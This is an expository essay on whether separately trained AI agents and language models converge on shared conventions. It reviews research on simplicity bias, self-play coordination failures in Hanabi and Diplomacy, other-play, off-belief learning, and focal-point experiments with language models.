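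Marty and colleagues tested this account on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Across their experiments, the predicted and actual amounts of data at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976. A more capable system may therefore abandon a simple solution that a weaker one still relies on. How easy a rule is to describe also depends on the learner, since prior knowledge built into its design can make some rules easier to describe, as can pretraining. Two systems with different designs or pretraining could thus favour simplicity equally strongly but differ in which rules are simple for them.

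Builders can also change networks' bias towards simplicity. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on work that traces this bias to ReLU, a popular function inside networks that replaces negative values with zero. They ran an automated search for better functions. For classifying images, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth curve very similar to one that researchers widely use, while a search that started from zero found wavelike functions that look nothing like the usual ones but work just as well. On tables of data, functions that favoured more complex solutions did better. When images contained several usable cues, the choice of function affected which cues the networks used. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions other networks that researchers designed to favour complexity.

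Minsky expected that minds looking for a way to add would find the same one, and neural networks that learn arithmetic provide a fairly direct test of this. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on the same data learned completely different ways to do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that one abstract algorithm accounts for these earlier results, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that the seemingly different solutions share a common geometry. Both findings support Minsky's expectation.

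The algorithm still leaves some details open. Roughly speaking, the networks arrange the numbers around a circle and add by rotating it. Seven numbers could go in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, or in steps of three, as 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. The second arrangement works just as well, because adding 1 always means moving five places around the circle. Neither arrangement is simpler for a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies a broader family of such operations, finds that networks share a general algorithm, but the number of representations they learn and the order in which they learn them vary with the random start.

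## How separately trained self-play agents diverge

Agents that play a cooperative game have to interpret one another, and in self-play each training run can develop its own code for doing so. This differs from modular addition, where two networks can arrange the numbers in different orders without harm because neither has to use the other's arrangement.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small signalling game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and can signal "on" or "off" to Bob without losing points. Bob then guesses which pet it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, and either player can end the game for a gain of 1 point.

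There are two perfect codes, since "on" can mean either cat or dog. The signals have no meaning when training starts, so chance decides which code a run adopts. If we leave the other options aside, a run might go like this:

1. Alice chooses her signals almost at random, but happens to signal "on" for 52% of cats and 48% of dogs.
2. When Bob sees "on", guessing "cat" earns $0.52 \times 10 - 0.48 \times 10 = 0.4$ points on average, and guessing "dog" loses as much. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so Bob begins to favour "cat" after "on", say 55% of the time.
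3. Signalling "on" for a cat now earns $0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 10 = 1$ point on average, which is more than "off" earns, so training strengthens that habit too.
4. Alice's signals become more informative, which makes it more profitable for Bob to rely on them, and so on until the pair scores 10 every time.

By then, training won't change the code, because no switch would raise the score. If Alice alone switched to the other code, the score would fall from 10 to −10, and if both switched at once, it would stay at 10. If Alice had first leaned the other way, the same steps would have produced the opposite code.

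If Alice and Bob use opposite codes, Bob always guesses wrong. If half of all runs adopt each code, agents from separate runs will average 0 points together. They would score 7 if Alice always gave up points to show Bob the pet, whichever runs they came from. But self-play favours a code, because a pair that trained together scores 10 with it.

### Hanabi

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes it as a type of cooperative solitaire. The players build five stacks, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. They can see one another's cards but not their own.

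On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand and uses one of eight tokens. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Discarding recovers a token but may throw away a card the team needed. Each correctly placed card earns a point, so the highest possible score is 25 (*A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, 2025).

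With so few hints, good teams give each one a meaning beyond its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu et al., 2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to get a partner to play the leftmost card. Any other colour would work as well, because swapping the colours throughout the game changes nothing else. Five colours can be reordered in 120 ways, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 120 equally good versions.

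Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They trained twelve agents with SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) for each design. They trained another twelve with SAD + AUX, which adds the task of predicting whether a card is playable or discardable. Every pair of agents trained with the same method then played 10,000 games together.

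| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but very poorly with one another. In one pair, the first agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". The partner would therefore risk a life by playing a card that the hint was not about.

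The extra prediction task raised the self-play score by only 0.12 points but the cross-play score by about 15. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encouraged the agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Whether a card is playable is a fact about the game, so learning to predict it tends to lead separate runs to the same answer, whereas the meaning of "blue" is up to the players. Judging by the last column, the worst SAD + AUX agent still averaged only about half a point with the other eleven, although it must have scored about 24 with itself.

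The size of the gap depends on what varies besides the seed. Hu and colleagues also tested a publicly released self-play agent, which scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. They chose it for its cross-play scores, so 20.99 is probably higher than usual. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in seed, which averaged 14.12 when playing together. Both figures are far above the 2.52 for SAD agents with different networks, though other differences in training may explain part of the difference.

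Agents trained with the same method don't necessarily coordinate better with one another than with other agents. Yu and colleagues also trained ten agents with each of two other self-play methods. Those trained with one of these, VDN, averaged 7.70 with one another but 9.97 with agents from the other two methods. For all three methods, an agent's score with a new partner correlated strongly (0.874 to 0.905) with how often that partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner.

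Small differences in code may matter less than differences in seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, using other-play, a method designed for coordinating with strangers. They varied details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the eleven versions that played well enough. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. But all eleven were variants of one basic algorithm, so they differed much less than agents built by rival companies might.

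Agents that play well with agents trained from other random seeds may still fail with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with the released agent that had scored 20.99 in cross-play. These teams averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of the games.

### Three players and seven

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) reduces the problem to a game called Tiny Hanabi. The first of three players learns whether the hand is A or B and gives one of two signals. The other two then each choose an action. Everyone gets 1 point if both actions match the hand, and nothing otherwise.

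MacQueen and Wright ran the training 30 times from different random starting points. Some runs settled on one code and some on the other, and players with opposite codes failed completely. If the runs were evenly split, three players from separate runs would share a code only a quarter of the time and get nothing otherwise.

The same researchers got a very different result in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game that they also tested with three players. They trained 900 sets of strategies with a closely related algorithm and compared them in groups of 30. The strategies differed noticeably from run to run, but each lost very little against strategies from other runs. Poker players don't need their opponents to understand them, so learning different styles matters less.

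Diplomacy has elements of both games. Seven players compete to control a map of Europe, but they need temporary allies to make progress. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version the players can't send messages, so allies have to guess one another's orders.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA averaged 78% against top human players in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, one copy of an agent played six copies of another, so the single copy would score about 14.3% if the two agents were equally good. The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, which had learned from human games, and with a second DORA trained from a different seed.

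| Lone agent | The other six | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

Every lone agent scored below par, so which agent looked stronger depended on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that different runs of DORA may converge to different equilibria. This evidence is less direct than the misread hints in Hanabi, because a lone agent may also do badly when it meets positions it never saw in training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that a retrained DORA scored 13% in a mixed population of agents. That project used human play to keep its agents from drifting too far from human conventions.

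### Newer agents

Plain self-play still produces similar failures. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) reports results from Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with a standard method scored 18.49 with their training partners and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. They also collided with or blocked the unfamiliar partners more often than they had before any training. Some of these partners followed simple scripts, so clashes between learned conventions may not explain the whole drop. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a population of trained agents that fell into distinct clusters. Agents were compatible with others in their cluster but not always with those outside it.

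Other tasks seem to leave less room for arbitrary codes. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that agents given ordinary independent training worked well with unfamiliar teammates in a task for mixed teams, and that rotating their partners during training made little difference. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), earlier researchers improved a self-play agent's coordination with strangers by training it in many different generated environments. Changing the layout presumably makes a habit such as always passing to the left of the counter less useful.

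The most surprising recent result comes from changing a single number. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents by self-play with a standard method that includes a bonus for keeping choices random. Researchers usually set this bonus low. Raising it barely changed the self-play scores but almost closed the gap with cross-play:

| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: cross-play |
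|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The bonus can stop codes from forming. In the signalling game, Bob gains 0.4 points by acting on Alice's slight lean, but this makes his choices less random. If the bonus outweighs the gain, the lean fades and showing Bob the pet becomes the best option. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, which treats interchangeable options alike. After training, they remove the randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action.

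This method doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play. The method also has a problem in the signalling game if showing Bob the pet loses 8 points instead of 3. Showing the pet would still earn 2 points overall, but agents with a large bonus learn to end the game for 1. The method would fail entirely on the number problem, as does Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which also treats interchangeable options alike.

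Language models, which learn from human text before they play any Hanabi, may not have the same gap. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of older models. Both models were also much weaker players than the self-play agents, so they may have had fewer elaborate codes that could conflict.

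### What the training rewards

The early Hanabi results refute the simple claim that agents good enough to get nearly perfect scores will all end up with the same conventions, but they leave open whether capability brings convergence. Forkel and colleagues' four-player agents scored more than 24 in self-play on both settings, while their cross-play score was 0.31 on one and 24.10 on the other, a gap that differences in skill can't explain.

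The training objective explains it better. Let $J(\pi, \pi')$ be the average score when one player uses strategy $\pi$ and the other uses $\pi'$. Self-play maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$. The score with a stranger, $J(\pi, \pi')$, is not part of the objective, so training gives an agent no reason to consider what a stranger would do. A sensible person in Alice's position who knew Bob was a stranger would pay to show him the pet.

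So these failures are weak evidence about reasoners who know that their partner is a stranger and try to match them. Hu and colleagues did try to discourage arbitrary codes by training agents level by level, as in cognitive hierarchy theory. In one set of trials, agents' scores with themselves rose from about 1 point at the first level to 7.22 at the fifth, but their scores with one another rose only from about 1 to 2.04. But these agents played poorly at every level, and a fixed series of training levels is a crude substitute for thinking about a particular partner.

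The successes don't show that capability produces agreement by default either. Forkel and colleagues chose the high bonus after measuring how well agents from separate runs played together, so they selected for agreement even though they did not train for it. They also found that two-player Hanabi agents trained with different bonuses were almost perfectly compatible only if both bonuses were high enough and close to each other. Agents with a simpler network needed a much larger bonus than those with memory. Builders working independently would have no particular reason to choose matching settings.

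## Agreeing on a method instead of an answer

Independent builders might avoid these failures by agreeing beforehand on how to train their agents, without agreeing on what the agents should do. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms can't discuss every situation in advance, but they could all adopt one learning rule and rely on it to produce compatible cars. Agreeing on the rule would still be coordination, but it could take far less effort than making thousands of separate agreements. If one rule were clearly better than the others, capable builders might find it without any agreement.

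### Pulling the worse lever

Hu and colleagues show what such a rule should do with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its prize, and otherwise they get nothing. The prize is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The strangers have no shared names for the levers, so they have no common way to tell the nine apart.

Self-play always settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, since two agents that train together can learn to pull the same one every time. Agents from separate training runs match only a ninth of the time, so they average about 0.11. The tenth lever, which self-play never chooses, is the best choice for them because they get 0.9 when they both pull it.

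A player doesn't need much confidence that her partner will pull the tenth lever to pull it herself. If her partner pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the tenth lever has an expected payoff of $0.9q$ and each of the others has an expected payoff of $(1-q)/9$, so the tenth is better if $q$ exceeds about 11%. But if she knows her partner came from ordinary self-play, $q$ is zero and she should pull one of the nine, as Treutlein and colleagues point out.

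Team reasoners would find the tenth lever by thinking about the game. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds it through training. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' strategies, $J$ their average score and $\Phi$ the set of symmetries. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, whereas other-play maximises

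$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

which is the average score when a randomly chosen symmetry $\phi$ relabels one player's strategy. Always pulling the third lever now scores 1/9, because the relabelling may turn it into any of the nine. Pulling the tenth lever still scores 0.9, because no symmetry swaps it with another. In the signalling game with the cat and the dog, relabelling would swap "on" and "off" half the time, so either code would average 0 and Alice would do better to show Bob the pet.

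In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random reordering of the five colours in every training game. If one agent uses a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card", its partner may see a red or a green hint instead, so the code doesn't pay. This raised the cross-play scores of both kinds of agent, while their self-play scores stayed at about 24:

| Method | Cross-play without other-play | Cross-play with other-play |
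|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 15.32 |
| SAD + AUX | 17.65 | 22.07 |

The 20 board game club members averaged 9.15 with a self-play agent and 15.75 with the best other-play agent. They still lost all their lives in 45% of the games with the other-play agent.

SAD agents trained with other-play still scored more than 8 points lower with one another than with themselves. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but more complicated networks could learn a wider range of strategies, and cross-play scores fell as their strategies diverged. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reordering the colours doesn't disrupt that code, so other-play couldn't prevent it.

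### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best rule that all builders could adopt. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the proof relied on the unstated assumption that the other-play objective has a single best solution.

*Label-free coordination* is a precise version of this problem. Every builder receives the same game with a different random set of labels, runs the agreed algorithm on it and enters one of the resulting agents. The agents then play together, and the best algorithm is the one that gives them the highest average score.

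Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1. Each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. The players can do no better than choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, both repeating or both switching would produce another mismatch, so they choose at random again.

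Two repeaters average 0 in the first round. If they match, which happens half the time, they earn 1 in the second round. If they don't, they again average 0. Their total averages ½, as it does for two switchers. But a repeater and a switcher who match in the first round always fail to match in the second, so their total averages −½. Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play learned both strategies equally well. If half of all agents repeat and half switch, random pairs average 0, the same as if they tossed coins in both rounds.

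Adding a third lever lets other-play settle the game, even though the players are no cleverer than they were with two. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round game with three levers. After a match, repeating is now better than switching, because a player who switches has to guess between two other levers. After a mismatch, both players can pull the one lever that neither has tried. If each match earns 1 and a mismatch earns nothing, they average 4/3, which is the best that strangers can do.

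Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each builder trains several agents, gives each a number that depends on how it plays, and enters the one with the highest number. A neural network with random weights computes the numbers from a record of the game with its labels removed. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal for label-free coordination, and in their experiments it came close to the best possible score.

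The repair works only if the builders all use the same random network. One network may give the higher number to repeating and another to switching, though neither network is better. The shared choice of network is a convention in Lewis's sense, because any other network would have worked as well if everyone had used it. The builders have replaced an arbitrary choice of lever with an arbitrary choice of rule. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which is to avoid such arbitrary choices.

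They are more hopeful about tie-breaking rules that builders might find natural, such as a preference for simple strategies. Repeating a choice that worked seems simpler than switching, and most people would probably repeat it. But this would work among builders in general only if they found the same things simple.

In another of their games, even a natural rule for breaking ties wouldn't help. The players have different tasks in the final round, so they are distinguishable from the start. After a mismatch, other-play therefore has one particular player switch levers while the other stays put. The choice of who switches seems arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random. But no optimal solution to the label-free problem has them do this, because choosing at random scores lower than a rule that everyone is certain to follow.

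They suggest letting builders share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. The experiment by Wolski and colleagues suggests that ordinary engineering details may not matter much, although half of the 22 versions of other-play they built played too poorly to include. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if builders had to choose their own tie-breaking rules.

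### Reading a partner's moves literally

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't need one. It targets the loop that creates codes in self-play, in which a hint's meaning depends on when players give it, and players decide when to give it based on its meaning.

Off-belief learning breaks this loop by having an agent interpret past moves as if a fixed *base policy*, usually one that chooses moves at random, had made them. The agent still assumes that future moves will follow the strategy it is learning. If a random player tells you that a card is green, you learn only that the card is green. But you expect your partner to use such facts sensibly, so you have a reason to give useful hints.

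The paper tests this on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice loses 5 points if she shows Bob the pet. Agents from separate runs all learned to show it, so every pair scored 5, whereas pairs of self-play agents from separate runs scored either 10 or −10. Agents trained level by level, as in cognitive hierarchy theory, did not learn this safe solution. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to guess at random even if he can see the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point. At higher levels, the agents adopted arbitrary codes.

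Call the base policy $\pi_0$ and the new strategy $\pi_1$. Let $Q(a)$ be the score that an agent expects from move $a$ if $\pi_0$ made all the past moves and $\pi_1$ will make all the later ones. The agent then chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi_1(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/T}},$$

where $T$, the *temperature*, controls how random its choices are. At a low temperature it nearly always makes the best move, and it divides its choices equally between moves that tie.

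For any base policy and any temperature above zero, there is exactly one such strategy. On the last turn of a game, the agent's beliefs about hidden cards depend only on the rules, what it has seen and the base policy, all of which are fixed. The value of each possible move is therefore fixed too, and the formula converts these values into one set of probabilities. That fixes the values of the moves on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, this argument fails at the last turn, because the agent's beliefs depend on what its partner's earlier hints meant, which the two agents are still learning.

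Even with the theorem, builders still have to agree on a base policy and a temperature. The choice of base policy is less arbitrary than it sounds, because any policy that ignores a player's private information, such as playing at random or always preferring to discard, leads to the same strategy. Builders can also repeat the process, using the level 1 strategy as the base policy for level 2, but then they have to decide how many levels to train.

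Off-belief learning also requires players to take turns. If both move at once, there are no past moves to interpret, and the method is no better than self-play. Builders can pretend that one player moves first and hides the choice, but this doesn't solve the game with ten levers. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so each lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 on average and the tenth is worth 0.09. At a low temperature, she picks one of the nine. The first player foresees this and does the same, so they match about one time in nine. If one builder used off-belief learning and the other used other-play, their agents would hardly ever match.

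In Hanabi, where players do take turns, the method works very well:

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The level 1 agents score 20.92, which is remarkable for agents that use no conventions. They know both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they play, and most of the rest are safe whatever their colour. Agents at higher levels gain about three more points by inferring more from each hint, and agents from separate runs still interpret one another's hints correctly. In the cat-and-dog game, however, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because small errors at one level grew at the next.

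### Training all the levels together

Hu and colleagues had earlier failed to get similar results from *K-level reasoning*, in which agents at each level learn the best response to the level below. In their 2020 trials, agents at level 9 averaged 10.26 when paired with themselves and 6.87 when paired with one another. At level 10, these scores fell to 6.54 and 2.05. In hindsight, the researchers found this unsurprising because such methods are bound to fail in the game with ten levers.

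Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results from the same basic idea. Training five levels one after another gave level-5 agents an average of 17.17 in cross-play, and training all five at the same time raised it to 22.14. They reached 23.29 by also training an agent to play well with every level and using it in cross-play instead.

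In sequential training, each level trains with a partner that no longer changes, so it can learn that partner's quirks. Level 5 agents scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs, and they lost all their lives in about 20% of those games. In simultaneous training, the level below starts out nearly random and keeps changing. An agent can't rely on a code that its partner may soon stop using, so it learns to depend more on the literal content of hints. Level 5 agents trained this way scored 23.47 with familiar level 4 agents and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones.

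This counts against the pessimistic reading of the earlier failure. It also makes the vagueness of Treutlein and colleagues' distinction between ideas and details look like a more serious problem. "Use K-level reasoning, starting from random play" is clearly a high-level idea, yet its cross-play scores ranged from about 2 to more than 22, depending on how the researchers implemented it.

### A ladder of conventions

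Off-belief learning is perhaps the best candidate so far for a source of canonical conventions. It starts from literal meaning, which any player can work out from the rules, and each level follows from the one below. If very different reasoners all worked through these levels, they might arrive at the same conventions without ever meeting. One test would be to compare the conventions at each level with those of skilled human players.

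Hanabi scores can't show which conventions players use, so Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) devised a more direct measure in *The Convention Gap*. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability that it won't fit the stacks, given only the literal meaning of the hints and the cards the player can see. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

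In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5. After ruling out the cards in view, the player is left with eight equally likely possibilities, three of which are playable. The literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail on only 10% of such plays, the gap is 52.5 percentage points, so their partners must be telling them something beyond the literal content of the hints. The extra information need not come from an agreed code, because a partner who just tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a gap.

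*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares off-belief agents with people who play on a public website. The agents' gap rises steadily from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, and the human players' gap is 26.16. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since the level 5 agents average 24.16 points a game and the people average 18.52.

About three quarters of the gap at level 5 comes from the habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. On a literal reading, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time. The agents in effect treat a colour hint as meaning "play this". People use colour hints in much the same way, with a gap of 40.9 points on these plays, compared with 40.3 for the agents. Across the situations that both groups commonly face, people are far closer to level 2 than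 to level 1, but not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

That is real but limited support for a canonical ladder. The agents never trained on human games, yet they came to interpret many hints the same way the people did. But agents with the same kind of network that were trained with other-play usually hint a card's number to signal that it is playable. So even in Hanabi, a capable learner that starts from a different method can settle on a different rule.

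People also use a kind of hint that no level of the ladder has learned, in which one player hints at card A to tell her partner to play card B. In the clearest cases, the partner receives a colour hint about one card and then plays another card that no hint has ever been about. On a literal reading of the hints, these plays should fail 69.6% of the time, but people fail at them only 5.7% of the time. Plays that follow a colour hint about a different card make up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of plays at level 5. They fail less often than a literal reading predicts, by 61.3 points for people and 13.7 points for level 5. A second collection of human games shows the same pattern.

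Fukushima and Puphal find that depth of reasoning alone does not explain this difference. They suggest that the ladder may not be able to express indirect hints, because an agent interprets a hint about card A as though the base policy had given it. If such hints never carry information about card B under the base policy, an agent at the next level has no reason to play card B. Adding more levels might therefore never produce the human convention.

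The human players' community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the players are weak evidence about what untaught people would do. But they do show that the ladder misses some effective conventions. For the ladder to be canonical, capable reasoners would need some reason to start with literal meaning and climb one level at a time, instead of searching directly for a good system, as the human community seems to have done.

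### Discovering symmetries and varying the kitchen

Two methods from 2025 try to reduce what builders have to specify. In one, Muglich and colleagues have agents discover symmetries for themselves. They define a symmetry more broadly, as any transformation that turns the best self-play strategies into others that are just as good. Each builder trains several agents by self-play, searches for transformations that keep their scores high, and uses these in other-play.

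In Hanabi, ordinary self-play agents averaged 4.02 with one another in this project. Other-play with all 120 reorderings of the colours raised the average to 8.61, and other-play with 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64. However, self-play scores can fall. In a version of Overcooked, they fell from 162.33 to 27.81, while cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8. The method also can't solve the two-round game with two levers, because no relabelling of moves turns repeating into switching. It depends heavily on the agents that supply the symmetries, so builders need to start by training similar ones.

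In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues keep ordinary self-play but vary the game. They begin with a simple task in which two players on opposite sides of a grid must reach different green squares. If the layout never changes, agents from one training run may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while agents from another learn the reverse. The researchers moved the players and squares at the start of every game, so these habits no longer worked. On a layout they had never seen, agents from separate runs scored 0.931 of the maximum, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player who responds perfectly to either habit.

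They then built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens for Overcooked. In tests with 80 people, the agents trained on these kitchens collided with their human partners less often than any other agents. People also rated them highly, although agents trained with a rival method in the test kitchens themselves scored more points. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

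That norm has an advantage over a code because it helps even if the partner doesn't follow it. An agent that watches its partner and gives way needs less prior agreement than one that expects the partner to go clockwise. But it needs time to watch, which the number problem doesn't allow. The builders' choice of training tasks may also affect which norms agents learn. All the agents in this project trained with the same generator, which took its walls from five standard kitchens. We don't know whether agents trained with different generators would learn equally compatible habits.

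### Choosing between good methods

Builders who each use an excellent method may still produce agents that don't understand one another. The off-belief learning paper, and later Cui and colleagues, tested agents with two unfamiliar partners. One was an other-play agent that signals playable cards by number. The other was similar but signals them by colour, because its builders had rewarded colour hints early in training.

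| Method | Same method, separate runs | With the number-hinting agent | With the colour-hinting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| K-level reasoning with a best response | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 |

The agents in the top row scored 22.81 with the number-hinting agent, as expected, since it came from the same set of other-play runs. The others did much worse with it. If one firm chose off-belief learning and another chose other-play, each firm's agents would score more than 21 with agents from separate runs of the same method, but the two firms' agents would average about 14 together. Moving from level 2 to level 4 of off-belief learning lowered the agents' score with the number-hinting agent from 15.99 to 14.46, as they became more committed to colour.

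A sensible builder could choose either of the bottom two methods, because their cross-play scores differ by less than half a point. One needs a simulator that can replay imagined positions, while the other requires training several levels at once, so the choice might depend on which is easier to set up. Builders could agree on a method in a single conversation. Without that conversation, they face much the same problem as Gauthier's two friends, who could have solved theirs by adopting the same description of it.

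## Whether language models choose the same focal points

Language models are a fairer test of whether reasoners converge by default than agents that learn Hanabi through self-play. Rival companies build the models separately, and researchers can tell each model in a prompt that it has to match a stranger's choice. Self-play gives an agent no reason to consider what a stranger would do.

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on the 28 multiple-choice questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models did the same picking, guessing and coordinating tasks as the human participants, except that the other player was another language model. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders, because language models often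 favour whatever comes first in a list.

The main analysis covers seven models that anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Aharon and colleagues also give a normalised coordination index for the Llama family and another for the Qwen family, each calculated from the pooled answers of that family's models. With five options, the index would be about 1 if answers were chosen at random and 5 if they were all the same.

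| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within a family, the models usually matched one another at least as well as people did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. Models from the same family agree more than models from different families, as one would expect if much of the agreement comes from a common origin.

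Even the family scores somewhat overstate how well the models coordinate. About a third of the pairs in the Llama pool, and half of those in the Qwen pool, are two runs of the same model. Shuffling the options also removes less of the order effect than it seems to. A model that always took the first option would match itself in every pair of runs with the same order, about a third of all pairs, and by chance in about a fifth of the others. It would score about 2.3, higher than the people in Nottingham, even though it would do no better than chance with a partner whose list was in a different order.

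GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions, but on a smaller scale. Aharon and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, which they limited to models that expose their full reasoning.

### Where people and models part ways

People in Nottingham who were trying to match each other's answers overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly divided their answers between two options. Another question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. People settled on money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models had scored slightly higher, at 2.8, when they were just picking a prize without trying to match.

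Models also chose numbers for reasons that few people would think of. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Choosing the only prime does single out one year, and two mathematicians might coordinate that way, but it fails with a partner who is looking for the round number.

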